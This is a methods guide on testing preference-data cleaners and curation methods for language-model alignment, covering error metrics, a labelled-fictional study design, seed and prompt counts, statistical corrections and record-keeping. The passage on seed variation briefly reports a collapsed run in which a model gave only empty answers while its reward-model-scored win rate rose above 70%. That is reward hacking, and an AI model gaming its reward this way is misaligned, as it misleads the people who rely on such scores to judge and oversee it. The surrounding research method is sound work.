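To measure how well a cleaner finds wrong labels, researchers can swap the chosen and rejected responses in some pairs, run the cleaner and calculate

precision = wrong labels flagged / all labels flagged

recall = wrong labels flagged / all wrong labels

Suppose a pool has 10,000 correctly labelled pairs and researchers swap the labels on 2,000 of them. A cleaner flags 2,500 pairs, including 1,500 of the swapped ones, so its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. Removing the flagged pairs leaves 500 errors among 7,500 pairs, an error rate of 6.7%. Flipping them corrects 1,500 labels but makes 1,000 others wrong, which leaves an error rate of 15%. Flipping reduces the number of errors only if precision is above 50%, which may help explain why removal usually beat flipping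 in PrefCleanBench.

Precision also depends on how many errors the pool contains. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) tested Cleanlab, a tool for finding label errors, on a collection of images. As the share of wrong labels rose from 5% to 40%, precision rose from 25% to 73%, while recall stayed near 85%. Precision rose because there were many more errors to find, even though the share of correct labels that the tool flagged also rose, from about 13% to 21%. Researchers should therefore test a cleaner at several error rates, including the low ones likely in well-labelled data.

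The procedure two recent papers use to compare training algorithms on noisy preference data would also work for comparing cleaners. *PLC-DPO* (2026) swaps each UltraFeedback pair with a probability of 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30%, and gives every method the same corrupted dataset. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) also uses the same swaps for every method, and makes them only in the training data.

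Researchers still need to train models on the cleaned data, because finding more errors doesn't guarantee a better model. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) added several kinds of noise to data for summarisation and dialogue. Raising the noise rate by 10 percentage points could lower the win rate by up to 30 points, but filtering out low-confidence pairs gave a significant benefit only for certain kinds of noise.

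The main reason to be cautious about random swaps is that they affect clear and close pairs equally often, while real errors are mostly in close pairs. Suppose half the pairs have a true margin of 3 and half a margin of 0.2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people mislabel 5% of the clear pairs and 45% of the close ones, so about 90% of real errors are in close pairs, compared with half of random swaps. A cleaning method that finds 95% of errors in clear pairs and 55% in close ones would have a recall of 75% on random swaps but only 59% on real errors.

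Pairs that were mislabelled before the experiment also distort the results. If a cleaner flags one, the test counts the correct detection as a false alarm. If the experiment swaps one, the swap corrects the label, but the test counts the pair as an error.

Researchers can make the added errors more realistic by swapping the chosen and rejected responses more often when the two are close in quality, as measured by a reward model that none of the cleaners uses. They can also imitate a shared bias toward longer responses by swapping pairs in which the rejected response is longer. Neither approach reproduces weak prompts or pairs in which both responses are bad, which are also reasons for cleaning.

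A test on real errors requires labels that people have checked. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) could use both real and artificial errors because some image datasets already have corrected labels. For preference data, several people could recheck a random sample of a few hundred pairs, including pairs that no cleaner flagged. Checking only the flagged pairs would give an estimate of precision but not recall.

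## A protocol worked through: controls, runs, statistics and records

Once a team has chosen its metrics, it can plan the comparison. The study below and its results are fictional, but its running times and noise levels come from published experiments. In it, a team wants to know whether any of five curation methods picks better preference pairs than random selection, and whether any gain carries over to new datasets, models and algorithms.

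### The question and the seven arms

Before training anything, the team writes down its main measure, the win rate against a model trained on a random half of the pool. Ties count as half a win. The team also writes down the smallest win rate it would consider worthwhile, 55%.

A written prediction makes a disappointing result harder to explain away. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) predicted that training a model on reasoning examples selected for their structure would beat training on an equally large random set by more than 2 points. The model trained on the selected set scored 69.5, and the one trained on the random set scored 69.0.

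Each of the team's methods ranks the pairs and keeps half of them:

| Arm | Pairs kept |
|---|---|
| Reward margin | The half with the largest margins |
| Committee vote | The half with the fewest reward models voting against the label |
| LLM judge | The half where a judge most clearly prefers the chosen response |
| Chosen quality | The half with the highest-scoring chosen responses |
| Prompt diversity | The half whose prompts cover the most tags |
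| Random half | A new random draw for each seed |
| Full pool | Everything |

Every method keeps half the data, so a random half can serve as the control for all five, and the team doesn't have to tune a cut-off. The team redraws the random half for each seed because a single lucky draw would make all five methods look worse. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), redrawing random selections of pretraining text produced standard deviations of up to 0.56 points, about as large as those from changing the training seed.

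### What each comparison answers

| Comparison | Question | View of fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Method against method, one epoch each | Which data is better under this recipe? | Fixed recipe |
| Method against full pool, one epoch each | Does curated data beat using everything? | Fixed recipe |
| Half for two epochs against full pool for one | Does the gain survive equal updates? | Fixed recipe |
| Each arm at its best setting from the same small search | Which data is better after tuning? | Tuned recipe |
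| Method against random half | Does the choice of pairs matter? | Random baseline |
| Method against random data at equal total cost | Is the choice worth its computation? | Random baseline |

The equal-update comparison checks that a win over the full pool doesn't just come from shorter training. Training the half-size sets for two epochs equalises the updates, but the model sees each pair twice. Training the random half the same way shows how much this repetition matters. Stopping the full-pool run halfway instead wouldn't help, because by then the model has seen a random half of the pool, which makes it almost a copy of the random arm.

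For the equal-compute comparison, the team needs to know how long curation takes. Yeh and Li report that six reward models can score all of Anthropic-HH in under six hours on four H200 GPUs. Training eight reward models and averaging their margins takes under 16 hours, while SFT and DPO together take less than 3.5 hours on the same hardware. If the actual times are close to these limits, scoring by committee takes more computation than training a model on the whole pool. The full-pool arm then also serves as the equal-compute control for a developer who wants to train only one model.

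### Counting the runs

The obvious design tests everything everywhere. Four pools, three base models, two alignment algorithms, three seeds and seven arms make 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 7 = 504 preference runs. Both algorithms can start from the same SFT model, so the study needs 252 of those. At PrefCleanBench's upper limits of two hours for SFT and 1.5 hours for preference training, on four GPUs, the total is

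252 × 2 × 4 + 504 × 1.5 × 4 = 5,040 GPU-hours

before any scoring. The actual total should be lower, because those limits have to cover Anthropic-HH, the largest pool, and most of these runs use much smaller datasets. If the time is proportional to the number of pairs, and the other pools are UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer3-Preference, the grid takes about 1,500 GPU-hours.

These figures assume two algorithms that need similar amounts of compute, such as DPO and KTO. In the study by Li, a run of an online reinforcement learning algorithm took over eight times as many GPU-hours as a DPO run. If PPO replaced KTO and had the same ratio to DPO, its 252 runs would take up to 12,900 GPU-hours instead of 1,500, and training the reward models would add to that.

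Scoring is cheaper. The team needs 691,200 judgements to compare each of the 432 models outside the random arm with its random counterpart on 800 prompts, in both orders. These would cost just under $1,500 at the prices and text lengths that Yeh and Li give for GPT-4o.

A two-stage design takes less computation. The team first screens all the arms on Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback, using one Llama model and DPO. It then takes the two best methods and both controls to PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer3-Preference, with a Qwen and a Gemma model, and adds KTO:

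| Stage | SFT models | Preference runs | GPU-hours, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, 7 arms, 3 seeds | 42 | 42 | 588 |
| Equal-update check, 6 half-size arms | 36 | 36 | 504 |
| Tuning check, 4 arms on one pool | 0 | 36 | 216 |
| Confirmation, 4 arms, 5 seeds | 80 | 160 | 1,600 |
| Total | 158 | 274 | 2,908 |

The tuning check tries six settings per arm, then retrains each arm's best setting with three new seeds. Even with both checks and more seeds for the finalists, the total compute is 42% below that of the full grid. The saved compute would also be enough for a small PPO test with four arms, two models and three seeds on one pool, which would take about 1,200 GPU-hours, plus the compute for reward models. The main risk is that screening drops a method that would have done well on the other pools or models.

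### How many test prompts

Even if two models are equally good, one will usually win more often on any particular set of prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formulas for this kind of noise. If a proportion p of n independent prompts are successes, the standard error of p is √(p(1 − p)/n).

PrefCleanBench used 200 prompts to calculate its win-tie rates. With that many prompts, a rate of 0.70 has a standard error of 0.032 and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.64 to 0.76. On Anthropic-HH, selection by prompt complexity had a win-tie rate of 0.760, and majority voting with removal had 0.705. If we treat the two rates as independent, the difference of 0.055 has a standard error of 0.044, so sampling error from the prompts alone is enough to make it unclear which method did better.

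To plan the test, the team needs the number of prompts that would reveal a win rate d away from 50%:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / d²

The 1.96 limits the false-positive rate to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. Detecting a true win rate of 60% takes 196 prompts, 55% takes 784 and 52% takes 4,900. The team settles on 800 prompts for each pool.

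The formula assumes independent prompts, but questions about one passage, or turns from one conversation, tend to succeed or fail together. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. To keep its prompts independent, the team takes only one from each conversation.

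Pairing by prompt makes the same test more precise. Some prompts get high reward scores from every model, and subtracting the two models' scores on each prompt removes much of this shared variation. If the two models' average scores have standard errors SE_A and SE_B, and their scores on individual prompts have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B)

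Suppose the two mean scores each have a standard error of 0.106. Their difference has a standard error of 0.150 without pairing, and 0.095 with pairing if the scores have a correlation of 0.6 across prompts. Getting the same precision without pairing would take 2.5 times as many prompts. A win rate is already paired, because the judge compares two answers to the same prompt.

Sampling several answers to each prompt also reduces the noise. In Miller's simple example, two answers per prompt cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under test.

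### How many training seeds

Evaluating on more prompts gives a more precise measurement of one trained model, but it doesn't show how much results vary between training seeds. Published error bars often omit this variation. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports a standard error of 1.32 points for a DPO model with a 16.8% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which is the error expected from sampling 805 prompts alone.

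Several recent papers measure variation between seeds. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran online DPO with three seeds for each of 54 combinations of data, judge, model and selection method. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing response pairs and repeated training with five seeds. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained Mistral 7B with SimPO and with its own algorithm, GAPO.

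| Study | Training | Seeds | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Online DPO, 1.7B to 7B models | 3 | Median 2.7, range 0.1 to 38.7 |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Fine-tuning on selected response pairs | 5 | 0.3 overall, 0.6 on AlpacaEval 2 |
| *Learning Where It Matters* | SimPO and GAPO, 7B model | 3 | 1.4 and 0.5 |
| Li | DPO and KTO, 1.5B model | 3 | 0.7 and 2.2 |
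| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | SFT, 35B model | 3 | 4.4 |

The range is too wide for the team to borrow one number with confidence. Three seeds also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. For the 4.4 points in the last row, the 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7. The choice of formula also matters with so few runs. Li trained a 3B model twice with DPO, scoring 16.45% and 12.43%, and reports a standard deviation of 2.01. The usual sample formula, which divides by n − 1 instead of n, gives 2.84.

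An average can also hide a failed run. Oh and colleagues found standard deviations above 10 points in nine of their 54 combinations, which they attribute to individual seeds that collapsed. One model ended up giving only empty answers while its win rate, scored by the reward model used in training, rose above 70%. The team therefore reads a sample of every model's answers, reports each seed separately and keeps collapsed runs in the results.

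Averaging over test categories can hide seed variation too. In *CaveBench* (2026), two SimPO runs both scored 57.2% overall but differed by 2 points on one group of 200 questions. Two KTO runs differed by 6.5 points on the same group.

Taking the median of 2.7 points, the team works out the standard error of a win rate near 50%, in points, when every seed uses the same prompts:

| | 200 prompts | 800 prompts | 5,000 prompts |
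|---|---|---|---|
| 1 seed | 4.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 seeds | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 5 seeds | 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 10 seeds | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Adding prompts cannot bring the error below 2.7 with one seed, and adding seeds hardly reduces it with 200 prompts. A small budget is therefore best split between prompts and seeds.

For scores that come from separate models, such as accuracy, the number of seeds needed in each arm is about

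2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the gain to detect. With σ at 2.7 points, a 5-point gain needs five seeds per arm and a 2-point gain needs 29. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, gives figures for a standard deviation of 5 points: 16 seeds for a 5-point gain and about 99 for a 2-point one. Few studies can afford that for a single setting, which is why the team relies on the average over several settings for its main result.

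Each seed should control every random step. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reran each training stage for each seed. Changing the seed only for DPO would leave out the variation from SFT. Drawing new training data can matter more than changing the seed at either stage. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) combined three independent draws of training data with eight seeds for an AI agent, and the training seed explained at most 10% of the variance.

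Pairing runs by seed helps only if the paired runs share a source of variation. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), each DPO model started from the SFT model with the same seed, so subtracting the SFT model's score from the DPO model's score removed the variation from SFT. The average gain was 0.089, with a standard deviation of only 0.010. The fictional team's arms have different SFT models and different data, so runs with the same seed number have little in common. If all arms shared an SFT model, pairing would help more and the study would need less compute, but it would no longer measure the effect of curation on SFT.

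### When different seeds give the same run

Extra seeds are useless if changing them doesn't change the training. In March 2026, Li reported a fault of this kind in the study's software. When several GPUs train a model together, PyTorch's DistributedSampler can shuffle the examples and divide them among the GPUs. The sampler has its own seed, which stays at 0 unless the program sets it. Li's program didn't, so the examples came in the same order in every run. The models also started from fixed pretrained weights, which left almost nothing random. DPO on the 1.5B model scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds.

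After correcting the fault, Li retrained the model and got 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%. The earlier runs would have given an error bar of zero, yet their score was about 2 points above the new average. SimPO's average fell further, from 43.44% to 38.67%. The five algorithms that Li retrained at this size kept the same order.

The fault also casts doubt on the spread between seeds in Li's comparison of 20 DPO variants. For 12 of the variants, the final training loss was identical across all five seeds, which Li attributes to the sampler. Yet every variant's accuracy differed between seeds, with standard deviations of at least 0.6 points. For those 12, the spread in accuracy probably came from something other than data order, so it isn't a reliable guide to seed variation.

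Data order alone can produce most of the normal variation between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained sets of five models and found that the standard deviation of their loss was 0.0072 when only the order changed and 0.0082 when the initial weights changed too. Preference training usually starts from existing weights, so keeping the data order fixed can remove nearly all the variation that a new seed is supposed to create.

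The team can check for this in a few minutes by logging the identifiers of the first 100 examples under two seeds, which should give different lists, and then repeating one seed, which should give the same list. It also compares the training losses and a checksum of the final weights. Identical scores are another warning sign. If the standard deviation is one point on a test of 1,319 problems, two independent runs will solve exactly the same number about 2% of the time, and three will do so about once in 2,000 times.

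### Many comparisons and lucky cut-offs

Screening compares five methods with random selection, which gives five chances of a false positive. If none of the methods works and the tests are independent, at least one will reach p < 0.05 in 23% of studies. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed when there is no real effect.) The full grid has 24 combinations of pool, model and algorithm, so testing each method in every combination would take 120 tests and produce about six false positives on average if none of the methods works.

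Two standard corrections set a stricter limit for each p-value. Here are the fictional screening results, with a standard error of 1.7 points for each win rate:

| Method | Win rate against random half | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee vote | 54.8% | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Chosen quality | 54.2% | 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| Reward margin | 53.7% | 0.027 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
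| LLM judge | 52.1% | 0.21 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| Prompt diversity | 50.4% | 0.81 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Holm's procedure works down the list and stops at the first p-value above its limit, so it accepts two methods. It keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure finds the last p-value in the list that is within its limit and accepts every method up to and including that one, so it accepts three. It controls the expected share of false positives among the accepted results, which is often good enough for screening. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, offers both procedures and applies them to every pairwise comparison, which makes it harder to correct for only the comparisons that a paper reports.

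Trying several cut-offs for a method and reporting the best one creates the same problem within a single row. Suppose four cut-offs are equally good and their scores differ only by chance. The best score will be above the true average 15 times in 16, and about half the time it will be at least one standard deviation above it (the chance that all four fall below that point is 0.84⁴, or about a half). With the median standard deviation between seeds of 2.7 points, the best score is on average 2.8 points too high.

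As with tuned training settings, the remedy is to retrain with new seeds and test on other prompts. New prompts alone aren't enough, because a model that had a lucky training run will also do well on them. *Learning Where It Matters* follows part of this rule by excluding its development seed from its reported averages.

The screening winner has the same advantage because it is the best of five. If all five methods were equally good, luck alone could raise the top score by up to 1.9 points. The team therefore uses the 54.8% only to choose finalists, and uses the confirmation stage to estimate the gain.

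### From confirmation to a published result

In the confirmation stage, chance enters through both the seeds and the prompts. Miller considers a bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, but it suits a design like this one. The team repeats these steps 10,000 times:

1. For each combination of pool, model and algorithm, draw five seeds from the five available, allowing repeats.
2. For each pool, draw 800 prompts from its 800, again allowing repeats, and use the same draw for every model.
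3. Average the judge's verdicts over everything drawn.

The middle 95% of the 10,000 averages is the confidence interval. With few seeds, the interval is too narrow, because a bootstrap understates the variance between seeds by a fifth with five seeds and by a third with three. The team corrects for this before reporting:

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Committee vote against random half | 53.1% | 50.5% to 55.7% |
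| Chosen quality against random half | 50.9% | 48.3% to 53.5% |
| Committee vote against full pool | 51.6% | 49.0% to 54.2% |

Only the committee vote beats random selection, and it still does after Holm's correction for two methods. Its gain is probably smaller than the 5 points the team had set as worthwhile. The comparison with the full pool is inconclusive. Since scoring by committee may take more computation than training on the full pool, a developer who wants one model has little reason to use the committee, but one who trains many models on the same pool can reuse the scores, so the small gain might be worth having.

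The paper should report all eight combinations separately as well as the average, because an average of 53.1% could include combinations in which the method did harm. It should also include the three methods that failed screening and the results of the equal-update and tuning checks. The interval covers chance variation in these eight combinations. Two new pools and two new models are too few to show how the method would do on other pools and models.

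### Records that another team needs

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Dataset version and the identifier of every training and test example | Rebuilding the same pools and splits |
| Each method's score and decision for every pair | Trying other cut-offs without scoring again |
| Code, library versions, hardware and container image | Rerunning the training and tracing software faults |
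| Settings, seeds and results of every run, including failed and tuning runs | Seeing how many attempts each method had |
| Model weights, or LoRA weights with the exact base model | Testing the same models on new prompts |
| Raw responses and generation settings | Scoring the same answers with another judge |
| Judge's exact version, prompts, settings, dates and full replies | Checking the verdicts and how the team read them |
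| Analysis plan with its date | Separating planned tests from later ones |

Example identifiers are worth recording even for public datasets. UltraFeedback has no test set, so Yeh and Li split it at random into 90% for training and 10% for testing, and another team can't recover that split from the percentages. Raw responses are also worth recording. Yeh and Li sample answers at a temperature of 1.0, so the same model will give different answers when run again.

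Good records can make up for some mistakes in training. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) didn't fix the training seed, so nobody can repeat its training exactly, but it released the LoRA weights, data and scoring code, which are enough to reproduce every reported analysis. It also trained each condition only once, and the released records can't show how much the results would vary between runs. Measuring that would take new training.

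Oh and colleagues describe a fuller release that includes training and evaluation code, judge prompts, dataset splits, seeds, and configuration files for the whole grid of experiments. A team with those files can rerun a single combination and check whether the result falls within the reported spread.

### When a hosted judge is withdrawn

A company that hosts a judge can change or withdraw it. Yeh and Li name the exact version they used, GPT-4o-2024-05-13, which is safer than a general name that the company can later point to a newer model. But if the company withdraws that version, nobody can score a new method with the same judge. A win rate from the replacement isn't comparable with the earlier ones, because the two judges may treat length, style or near-ties differently.

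The old verdicts remain useful for checking the original statistics. To add a new method, researchers have to score the old and new models with the same judge. If they have the raw responses, this takes 1,600 judgements per model, two for each of the 800 prompts because the judge sees both orders. If they have only the weights, they must generate the responses again. If they have neither, they must retrain every model, at up to 14 GPU-hours each. If the new judge ranks the old methods differently, the paper should report both rankings, since the original conclusion depended on the judge.

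The damage is worse if the withdrawn model also curated the data. Others can still use the stored scores to reproduce its selection from the old pools, but nobody can apply the same method to a new pool. A replacement model with the same prompt is a new curation method and needs its own test.

To prepare for this, the fictional team uses a second judge with downloadable weights from the start and archives a copy. It also sends the hosted judge the same 100 stored comparisons every week to detect unannounced changes in its behaviour. If the hosted judge becomes unavailable, the team can still score new methods with the archived one, and the team already knows how often the two agreed.
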